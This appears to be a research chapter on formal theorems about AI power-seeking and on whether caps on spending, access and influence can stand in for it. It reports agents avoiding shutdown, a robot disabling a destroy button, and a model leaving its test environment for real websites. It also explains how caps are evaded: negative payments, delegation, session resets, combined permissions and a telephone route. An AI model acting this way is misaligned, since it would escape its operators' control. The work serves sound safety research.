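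An action can be optimal for most goals without seeking POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average over goals, so a minority of goals for which a state is very valuable can raise its POWER, even though other states are better for most goals.

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. Their condition concerns a decision procedure that takes a parameter setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of the setting turns every case where it chooses the first set into a case where it chooses the second. If $n$ permutations do this, and no two of them turn such cases into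 the same setting, then among the permuted versions of any setting, at least $n$ times as many lead to the second set as to the first.

Their example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a player that maximises utility chooses death. Swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit makes the player choose survival, so for each assignment of utilities that favours death, at least two favour survival. In the door example, the same argument with two servers gives the ratio of 12 rankings to six.

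The procedure doesn't have to be rational to be retargetable. One that always picks the worst outcome is retargetable, and so is one that picks at random. A procedure isn't retargetable if it makes the same choice at every setting. Policy 1 goes to Store under every reward function, so the theorem can't be applied to it directly. Turner and Tadepalli explain that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the trained policy. Their theorem is therefore about the range of policies that training might produce, but a verifier has a particular policy to examine. They also speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, since a method that can teach an agent many tasks must respond to changes in the reward.

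### From usefulness to pursuit

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems don't support the fears people base on them. Showing that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals doesn't show that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

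Turner and colleagues' theorem mainly supports the claim that agents avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that this explains why an agent already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. An agent with more POWER is better able to achieve its goals, but those goals could be benign, such as saving whales.

Thorstad also shows that the theorem's predictions depend heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The theorem then predicts that most agents will go there. In the door example, splitting Off into ten such states makes 13 end places, so an agent with random goals would choose Dreamland 77% of the time, compared with 25% for the original Off. If the prediction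 is right, shutdown avoidance is easy to fix by adding Dreamland states. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all ten states as the same thing, counting states was already a poor guide to its behaviour.

The third objection is that the number of shuffled goals favouring an act doesn't show how likely the act is. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a shuffled counterpart with those values swapped, but the person was never close to being that counterpart. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more shuffled versions that favour crime without making the person any more likely to commit one.

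This objection is strong. Brown and Young's results with maze agents support it, and it applies equally to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Thorstad's own optimism is based on weaker evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to such a question is little evidence of what it would do as an agent with the opportunity.

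The best available reply to Thorstad's paper is Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, although it responds to an earlier version. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can choose from. A position gives more power if its set is larger, in any of several senses.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose it. Tarsney gets a much stronger result when the smaller set of lotteries lies entirely inside the larger one, without touching its boundary. Every expected utility maximiser then prefers the position with the larger set, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. This holds for each such agent individually, so it doesn't depend on shuffling goals.

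Such an agent will also take risks to reach a position of greater power. Suppose one position gives an even chance of two outcomes, and another lets the agent set the chance of either anywhere between 10% and 90%. An agent that values its preferred outcome at 1 and the other at 0 expects 0.5 from the first position and 0.9 from the second. To move from the first to the second, it would accept up to a 44% risk of getting nothing.

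Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices open some options and close others. In the power-seeking theorems, the larger set of options often contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and Tarsney shows that this is sometimes not enough to make random agents favour the larger set. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first choice is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so going down gives strictly more power. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up and the others go down, so random agents are equally likely to do either. Tarsney concludes that the options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals, and that the prediction that agents seek power works best for those with a good chance of near-absolute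 power.

Even there, the result depends on what counts as an outcome. If an agent cares how it became rich, "rich" and "rich by robbing a bank" are different outcomes. Robbing the bank then removes every honest outcome from the set, so the new position is not larger. Likewise, taking power from humanity removes every outcome in which humanity kept it. Tarsney's argument therefore gives good reason to expect agents to pursue power when they can gain it without losing anything they care about. It doesn't show that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree, and Tarsney claims only to partly vindicate one premise of the larger argument. How much trained agents care about what they would destroy is an empirical question.

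### A limit on gains in power

A rule against gaining power can be useful whether or not agents tend to seek it. Suppose the rule forbids any action that raises the agent's expected POWER by more than some threshold. Given an environment model and a distribution of goals, POWER is a fixed number for each state, so the rule determines which actions are allowed in each state. This makes it an input-output specification. If several policies each follow the rule, any mixture of them does too, which isn't always true of "pursues a single goal".

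Unfortunately, this rule allows almost everything. From state $s$, the agent can always take action $a$ and then do as well as possible, so its best value from $s$ is at least $R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]$, where $s_a$ is the state that follows. Substituting this into the definition of POWER gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{POWER}(s_a)] - \mathrm{POWER}(s)\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{POWER}(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[R(s_a)]\big)$$

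With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most $(1-\gamma)/2$, so a single action can raise expected POWER by at most 0.05 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and by at most 0.005 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The increase is small because anything the agent can do after a move was already available to it by making that move. Policy 2 loses POWER as it moves from the open Hub (0.80) to the Corridor (0.67) to Server 1 (0.50), so it satisfies the rule with a threshold of zero.

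Larger increases come from other people's actions. The operator raises the agent's POWER from 0.67 to 0.80 by opening the door, but the rule constrains only the agent's actions. If the agent could get the operator to open the door just by sending a message, its POWER at the locked Hub would already be 0.80, and sending the message would not raise it.

Empowerment over a fixed number of steps behaves differently. At the locked Hub, an agent that can send this message could be in Off, Store or the Corridor after two steps, which gives 1.58 bits. After sending it, the agent has 2 bits. This gain of 0.42 bits would narrowly exceed a limit of 0.4 bits per action, so the limit would rule out the message. But the result depends on the number of steps. Over three steps, the agent has 2 bits both before and after sending the message, so the same limit would allow it.

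A rule can exclude some policies if it compares the available actions with each other, as Turner and colleagues do. Suppose the default is Store and no action may lead to a state with POWER more than 0.1 above the default's. The Corridor's POWER exceeds Store's by 0.17, so the agent must choose Off or Store when the door is open. Policy 1 passes and Policy 2 fails. With a threshold of 0.2, both pass.

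The result also depends on the goals we average over. Suppose the developers think an agent's goals could concern only Off and Store, so they give the other places a reward of 0. The Corridor then has a POWER of 0, and opening the door adds nothing to the agent's POWER at the Hub. Leaving the servers out of the goals hides the ability the rule was supposed to limit. The power-seeking theorems avoid choosing a distribution by counting shuffled versions of every distribution, but a numerical threshold requires choosing one.

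### Penalties for changing abilities

Researchers have proposed similar comparisons to stop AI systems from causing side effects. Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a list of extra goals and penalises each action by how much it raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve them, compared with a baseline. Relative reachability penalises the agent only when states become harder or impossible for it to reach, compared with the baseline.

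To apply them to the door example, let the extra goals be to reach each of the four end places, ignore discounting, and add an action that leaves the agent waiting at the Hub. These are the penalties at the open Hub:

| Move | Baseline is waiting | Baseline is Store, all changes count | Baseline is Store, only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Store | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 2 | 3 | 1 |

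Both methods give the figures in the first column. An agent that waits keeps all four options, while going to Store closes three of them and entering the Corridor closes two. With waiting as the baseline, Policy 2's first move therefore gets a lower penalty than Policy 1's. If the baseline is Store, attainable utility preservation penalises the Corridor most, because entering it opens two servers and closes Store. Relative reachability does not count the servers, since gaining access is not a loss.

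These penalties suit their original purpose reasonably well. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, and both penalties discourage breaking it if the baseline leaves the vase alone. They are less suited to restricting power. Relative reachability penalizes reductions in what the agent can reach, not increases, and attainable utility preservation restricts power only if the baseline is an action that gives the agent little power.

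### Whose power?

Heitzig and Potham note that both penalties take the agent's perspective and don't measure what people can do. The same is true of a limit on POWER. An agent might lock its operator out of a building without gaining new options itself. Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands formally when POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

Measuring one person's power isn't enough. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that tries to increase its user's empowerment while a bystander is present. The assistant can increase the user's present and future empowerment at the bystander's expense, for example when it controls a bottleneck that both people need.

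Heitzig and Potham instead design an objective based on the power of everyone affected. For each human $h$ and each possible goal $g$, they estimate the discounted probability $C_h^g$ that the human would reach $g$ by trying. This uses a model of human behaviour that includes mistakes. They then define the person's power in bits as

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \big(C_h^g\big)^{\zeta}$$

With $\zeta = 2$, the value they prefer, someone who can reach any of four outcomes with certainty has 2 bits of power. Someone with only a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four they choose has 0 bits, the same as someone with only one available outcome.

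To combine different people's power, they use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

which gives most weight to those with the least power. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0. If one of them loses that bit and the other rises to 10 bits, the total falls to −0.0014, so no gain for one makes up for the other's loss. Finally, they combine these totals over future times and over uncertain events into a long-term measure.

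Designers could require that this measure never fall. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. That seems likely whenever people are about to lose options whatever the system does. They instead analyse a robot that favours actions with a higher value but doesn't always choose the highest. In simple models, the robot offers people a limited menu, since people choose badly from a very long one. It also asks for confirmation before irreversible actions. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and discount the future by 1% per step, it carries out a command after one confirmation.

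The results on shutdown are mixed. In a model with pause and destroy buttons, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose the robot's help if they pressed that one. It may also disable the pause button if people depend heavily on the robot or if it expects them to press the button too often. Heitzig and Potham add that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand, and might mislead people about one another if this improved their prospects. They aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when measured human power increases, though someone who wants a guarantee that people can shut the system down would probably disagree.

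### Estimating power in large environments

Computing POWER exactly means finding an optimal policy for each of many reward functions, which is easy in an environment with six places but infeasible for a web browser. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives two algorithms for its own measure. One works backwards from the final states, and the other approximates the measure with reinforcement learning. Both algorithms start from a given world model.

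To guarantee that an agent's power stays below a threshold, we need an upper bound on what it could achieve. But training policies for various goals gives an estimate that errs on the low side, because training may miss policies that achieve more.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses records of what agents did, so it doesn't need a world model. Its tool, EELMA, converts text observations and actions into lists of numbers, then trains networks to predict which later observation belongs to which earlier one, with and without knowledge of the action. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much the action influenced the future. In a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the estimates agreed well with direct calculations, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

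Agents that performed better usually had higher estimated empowerment. When agents were not told to reason before acting, their estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. On three of the four kinds of website in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. On shopping sites there was no clear relationship, perhaps because those tasks required reasoning about prices more than navigation.

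An agent can get a high estimate even when it fails its tasks. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but scored as high as better agents, because in 40% of its runs it left the test environment for real websites. A safety monitor should detect this kind of influence over the environment, which has nothing to do with the task. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smallest models scored highest because their invalid requests produced many different error messages. A monitor that relied on the score would raise a false alarm in that case.

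Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimate could identify when an agent gained access. They removed automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. For usernames alone, the difference was not statistically significant. True values of this quantity can't be negative, so the estimates are rough, but they did distinguish valid from invalid credentials without using a definition of a password.

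However, the agent had to log in to do its job, and a limit of 0.2 bits per action would have flagged that step as power-seeking. The same problem arises in Tarsney's framework, where free information never shrinks the set of lotteries an agent can choose from and often enlarges it. A strict rule against gaining power would therefore stop an agent from reading its instructions. Developers could exempt the access a task requires, but they would then have to list it, and a general measure of power was attractive because it seemed to make such lists unnecessary.

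EELMA also differs from the empowerment that Klyubin and colleagues defined, because it estimates the influence of the actions an agent actually takes under its own policy, not the most influence it could have. Policy 1 and Policy 2 both make a fixed choice in every state, so once the state is known, the action adds no information about the future, and both policies have an effective empowerment of exactly zero. An agent that took the Corridor to the servers at every opportunity would score lower than one that wandered around the Hub at random.

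The estimate subtracts one approximate lower bound from another, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Song and colleagues add that it doesn't capture influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it could miss an agent that persuades its operator to open a door.

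## Can caps on resources, access and influence stand in for not seeking power?

A cap is a fixed limit on what an agent may hold, reach or affect, such as "this agent never spends more than 100 euros", whereas "this agent doesn't try to get rich" describes a disposition. The spending cap is a safety property because any violation happens at a particular payment, which a complete log would show. Checking it doesn't require choosing which goals to average over, as a limit on POWER does. But people set caps because they worry about something broader than the quantity being capped.

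### A spending limit

Suppose an agent pays bills and may spend at most 100 in total. If it sees only the current bill, no input-output specification expresses this limit exactly. With two bills of 60, a policy that pays only the first and a policy that pays only the second both comply, but a mixture of the two policies can pay both bills and spend 120.

To fix this, we add a counter $t$ to the state, which holds the total spent so far. It starts at 0, and a payment of $x$ changes it to $t + x$. Before each payment, the check is

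$$x \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad t + x \le 100$$

The inductive invariant is $0 \le t \le 100$. It holds at the start, when $t = 0$. If it holds before a payment request, it also holds afterwards, because a payment that passes the check keeps the total between 0 and 100 and a refused payment leaves the total unchanged. So it holds however many payments the agent requests. The check therefore enforces a limit on the whole history by constraining one input, the pair $(t, x)$.

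| Requested payment | Total before | Total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | Paid |
| 35 | 40 | 75 | Paid |
| 30 | 75 | 105 | Refused |
| 25 | 75 | 100 | Paid |

The condition $x \ge 0$ is easy to forget. Without it, a "payment" of −50 after the first two would lower the counter to 25, and the agent could then pay out another 75. It would have spent 150 in all, although the counter never went above 100. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for running language-model agents, reports that an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a negative share to another agent.

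The check must also come before the resource is used. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) point out that the number of tokens (word-pieces) used by a call to a language model is available only when the call ends. One of their agents had a budget of 40,000 tokens and had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it. *Concordat* avoids most of this problem by limiting each reply to the tokens left in the budget.

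Two payments of 60 that arrive at the same moment could both pass, because the counter is still at 0 when each is checked. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, therefore recommends checking the remaining amount and reserving it in one indivisible step.

A verifier could try to prove that a network passes the check for every $t$ and $x$. Having a small program outside the network make the check and block payments that fail is usually simpler. The limit then holds for any network, as does a proof that no strategy reaches a server, and this is the main advantage of caps over proofs about the network.

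### Resource caps

Caps on money and computing are already in everyday use to stop expensive accidents. Ye and Tan describe a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a \$47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets.

Ye and Tan set limits on tokens, calls, time and money, and had an outside monitor stop an agent when it reached one. They tested this on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another testing it and asking for revisions. Some runs had a cap of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and the others had no token cap and up to six rounds. The caps reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with caps and 60.0% without. That difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but a test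 this small could easily miss a real drop in the share solved. The token cap itself probably did little, because the capped agents used only about 7% of it on average. The limit on rounds and the prompts that told agents their remaining budget probably caused most of the reduction.

An operator may also want to know the worst case before starting a run. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study workflows in which each task has a limited number of attempts, and a task that fails can trigger a repair, which sends work back to an earlier task and restores its attempts. If each task has its own limit on repairs, two tasks can keep repairing each other forever. A single limit $R$ on repairs across the whole workflow prevents this, and the total number of attempts is at most $R + 1$ times the sum of the individual attempt limits. For example, three tasks with three attempts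 each and a limit of two repairs can make at most 27 attempts.

To cap copies of an AI system, the operator has to track how many are running. A cap on computing power also limits copies, because every copy needs some. Both caps cover only the machines that the operator controls, so the operator's count leaves out any copy running on somebody else's computer.

A spending limit also doesn't limit wealth. An agent with a spending limit of 100 can buy something for 100, sell it for 150, and end up with more than it started with. A cap on its balance would address this, but other people can raise the balance by sending money. The cap must therefore hold for their actions as well as the agent's, for example by having the account reject deposits that would exceed the cap.

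### Access caps

An access cap lists the credentials, files and network addresses that an agent may use. Developers can write such lists in a permission language so that a program can enforce and analyse them. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains one such language, Cedar, in which each rule permits or forbids someone to perform an action on a resource, possibly under conditions. A rule might permit an agent to read files in a reports folder unless they are confidential. Writing the rules takes effort, so *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a language model draft Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then revises them in response to automatic criticism.

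A rule against sending anything to the network after reading a secret file needs a record of what the agent has read. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what the command reads, writes and sends, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. Every file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", that is copied along with its contents. An agent can upload a public report, but if it copies a secret inventory into the report, the same upload command fails. The labels work like the counter in the spending limit. Policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so a policy writer can prove that a rule like the one about secret files holds for runs of any length.

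Some permissions can be used only a limited number of times, such as permission to send one message. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, prove by induction, and also in Lean, that the use of each permission stays within its quota. Their system counts each use before the action and doesn't restore it if the action fails. But each quota limits only one permission, and several permissions can allow the same action. Suppose the first permission on a list allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. If a developer widens the first to cover either file, the agent can delete A twice without exceeding either quota.

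To catch such problems, Shivakumar and colleagues check whether every sequence of actions that was possible before a revision is still possible after it. Of 51 revisions, their checks approved all 21 that passed this test and none of the 30 that failed. The test protects useful work but doesn't ensure safety, because a revision can keep every old sequence and still permit new ones, as when the quota rises from one message to two. To find forbidden sequences, they search all runs up to a given length, and the computation required grows quickly with that length.

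Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track which earlier events may have influenced each action. Their policy can block an email if both an untrusted document and a secret file may have influenced it. They guarantee that denied actions won't run, provided the monitor intercepts every relevant action and keeps accurate records.

| System | What the proof or guarantee covers | Measured cost |
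|---|---|---|
| Sistla and colleagues | Chosen invariants of the policy, for runs of any length | The monitor blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another |
| Shivakumar and colleagues | Each permission's quota, and the workflows that survive a revision | About 0.1 s to check a revision; 0.8 s to search runs of up to six events and 154 s for up to eight |
| Palumbo and colleagues | No action runs if the policy denies it | Success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% on one benchmark |

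These guarantees all concern a formal description of the system. *FAVA* (2026) uses an SMT solver to check whether restricted data can reach a forbidden destination. Its soundness claim likewise covers only the graph of permissions, not the step that extracts this graph from ordinary language.

A correct policy can also lose its meaning on the way to enforcement. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice, and the system turns this into a credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Let $P$ be the set of effects the policy permits, $E$ the set of effects the credentials and checks actually allow, and $\alpha$ a translation of those effects into the policy's terms. The restriction survives only if

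$$\alpha(E) \subseteq P$$

Checking this requires a complete description of what each tool does. If a tool's developer changes it to forward data to an outside service, the old description becomes wrong even though the tool's name and inputs stay the same.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a theorem with four conditions that together keep every protected effect within a ceiling the user set. The conditions are that the monitor checks every such effect, the monitor's description of each action covers everything the action can do, the agent can't control the monitor, and any authority passed to other agents stays within the ceiling too. All four concern the surrounding software, which is much easier to inspect than the network or its goals.

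### Influence caps

Caps on spending and access work because each step changes the record by a known amount. It is much less clear what to count when capping influence on people's beliefs and decisions.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. Whether a message counts as manipulation depends on the objective behind it. A cap on manipulation in this sense would therefore require identifying the system's goals, which caps were supposed to avoid.

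Researchers can measure effects on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who interact with a model to people who see static cards, and reports changes in belief as odds ratios. For example, if 33% of the first group and 20% of the second change their minds, the odds are about 1 to 2 and 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is about 2. This is an average effect on a group and doesn't show which people would have changed their minds anyway, so a monitor can't add it up message by message. The result is also available only after the influence has happened. A change in belief isn't necessarily harmful, since people also change their beliefs when they learn something true.

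A monitor could instead score each message before the AI sends it. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) proposes a "manipulation coefficient" between 0 and 1, calculated from a text's representation inside a language model. Blocking texts above some score would be easy to implement and verify. But the score describes the wording, and the same wording can have very different effects. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found large differences in persuasiveness between studies, and research in which users saw some manipulative behaviours as ordinary assistance.

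*Who's in Charge?* (2026) addresses the worry about power more directly. It rates real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from none to severe, by their potential to disempower the user. A conversation gets the highest rating for actions if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. Because the rating measures potential, it doesn't show whether the AI changed any decision.

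| Quantity | Can a monitor know it before a message goes out? | Does it reflect the effect on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages or people contacted | Yes | Hardly |
| Score for the wording | Yes | Uncertain |
| Rating of how much a user hands over | Only for the conversation so far | Potential effect only |
| Change in belief against a control group | No | Yes, on average |

A monitor can reliably cap only simple counts, such as the number of people an agent contacts. These are access caps, applied to people instead of files. They help against mass persuasion, but one message to the right person can matter more than a thousand others.

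### A telephone in the Store

In the door example, "never enter the Corridor" is an access cap. It also keeps the agent out of the servers, because in the model the Corridor is the only route to them.

Suppose the Store has a telephone. The agent, which is a program, calls an employee and asks to be copied to Server 1. If the employee agrees, the agent reaches a server without entering the Corridor. The set consisting of the Hub, Off and Store is no longer an invariant, because a step now leads from Store to Server 1. Policy 1 obeys the cap but always goes to the Store, where it can use the telephone.

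The developers can add the telephone to the model and assume the employee will do anything the agent asks. To guarantee that the agent stays out of the servers, they must then also forbid the Store, so the agent can only go to Off. That is safe, but the agent can no longer do any useful work in the Store.

Even with the missing route added, the agent could still use a server by asking the employee to do something there on its behalf. The developers wanted the agent never to use a server, even through someone else. They substituted "never in a server" for that, then substituted a cap on the Corridor for "never in a server", so the cap is two steps away from what they wanted.

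### Many agents and many sessions

A hundred agents that may each spend 100 can spend 10,000 together, and no agent's log will contain a violation. Delegation can cause the same problem. In a case Zhou and Zhang describe, an agent permitted to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each permitted to buy one, and they buy two.

The solution is to split the budget instead of copying it. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that what an agent $A$ spends itself, $c_A$, plus the budgets it gives to the agents below it, is at most its own budget:

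$$c_A + \sum_{A'} B_{A'} \le B_A$$

If each agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives to other agents never exceeds its own budget, then, by induction from the lowest agents upwards, the whole tree stays within the budget at the top. For example, a first agent with a budget of 100 might keep 20 and give two others 50 and 30. The agent with 50 can divide it further, but its branch can never spend more than 50. A program can check the planned budgets in a single pass before any agent runs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings of this general kind, including limits on irreversible effects and the length of the delegation chain, and no agent in the chain can raise them.

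Some protocols rely on other software to track total spending. In *AIP* (2026), a credential states how much an agent may spend, but the check on the credential doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. Unless the surrounding software does, the stated limit doesn't cap the agent's total spending.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a payment went through, for example because the connection failed. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proves that total exposure stays within the original budget even then, by counting every unresolved operation at its maximum. An honest agent may therefore run out of budget before spending all of it.

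All these results need a common record, which agents belonging to different owners don't normally have. Access caps can work without one, because if no agent can reach an address, even with outside help, the group can't reach it either. But agents can still combine their permissions. If one agent may read secret files, another may send email, and the two can exchange messages, the group can email the contents of those files, which neither agent could do alone.

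Caps that reset leave a similar gap, since a limit of 100 per session allows 3,000 over 30 sessions. The quota theorem of Shivakumar and colleagues starts from a fresh task. They also certified a change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised an agent's free messages from five to ten per time window, but the certification covers only a single window. A counter that never resets would close the gap, but it would also stop any agent that works long enough. A monthly limit is a reasonable compromise because it slows accumulation and gives people time to notice. It doesn't cover files, contacts or running programs that an agent leaves behind in one session and can use in the next.

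### What a capped agent can still do

The proof for the spending limit doesn't depend on what the agent buys, so it holds equally for an agent that would seize every opportunity for more power if the cap allowed it. The cap restrains such an agent without removing its tendency to seek power, just as packing protects a glass without making it less fragile. To conclude that a capped agent is fairly harmless, we also need to assume that an agent with those resources and that access can't do much damage. This is plausible for many caps on computing, but much less plausible where a single permitted action, such as deleting a file or sending a message, can cause serious and irreversible harm.

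Sistla and colleagues' system blocked every attack in their tests that it could model, but they excluded attacks that break no rule about system operations or data flow. For example, an agent might write code that is harmful because of what it does for its users. They think no formal guardrail can prevent such attacks without making the agent less useful.

The implementation can fail too. In their own work, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases where a limit was declared but not enforced. They also found 47 checks in released code that passed when what they were meant to check was missing. A spending limit can have the same fault if nothing reports payments to the counter, because the total stays at 0 and every payment passes. Operators can test for this by attempting a payment that the limit should block.

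The effect on useful work varies a lot. Palumbo and colleagues measured a drop in task success from 83.7% to 62.5%, while successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Under a stricter policy from earlier work, only 33.2% of ordinary tasks succeeded. But when Palumbo and colleagues enforced an airline's customer-service rules, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Those rules were part of the task, and the monitor gives the reason for each refusal, so a refusal can also help the agent correct a mistake.

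Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing this drawback by having the agent consider permissions when it chooses a plan. For example, an agent that has to analyse records could do so locally or send them to an outside service. If both give good enough results, the agent should choose the plan that fits its existing permissions, and ask for more only if no such plan exists.

Denied requests also provide some evidence about an agent's disposition. If an agent repeatedly requests access that its task doesn't need, the log records the attempts even though the agent gains nothing. This evidence is ambiguous, because the agent may have made a mistake or followed malicious instructions hidden in a document. The absence of such requests is even weaker evidence, because an agent that knows about the cap may see no point in trying.

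Caps can therefore support a claim about an agent's power without showing whether the agent seeks power. In the door example, the agent's POWER at the Hub with the door open is 4/5, and forbidding the Corridor reduces it to 2/3, whatever the agent's goal. That reduction is only as certain as the model's list of routes. The list becomes less reliable as agents get more capable, because they are more likely to find a route, like the telephone, that the developers left out.
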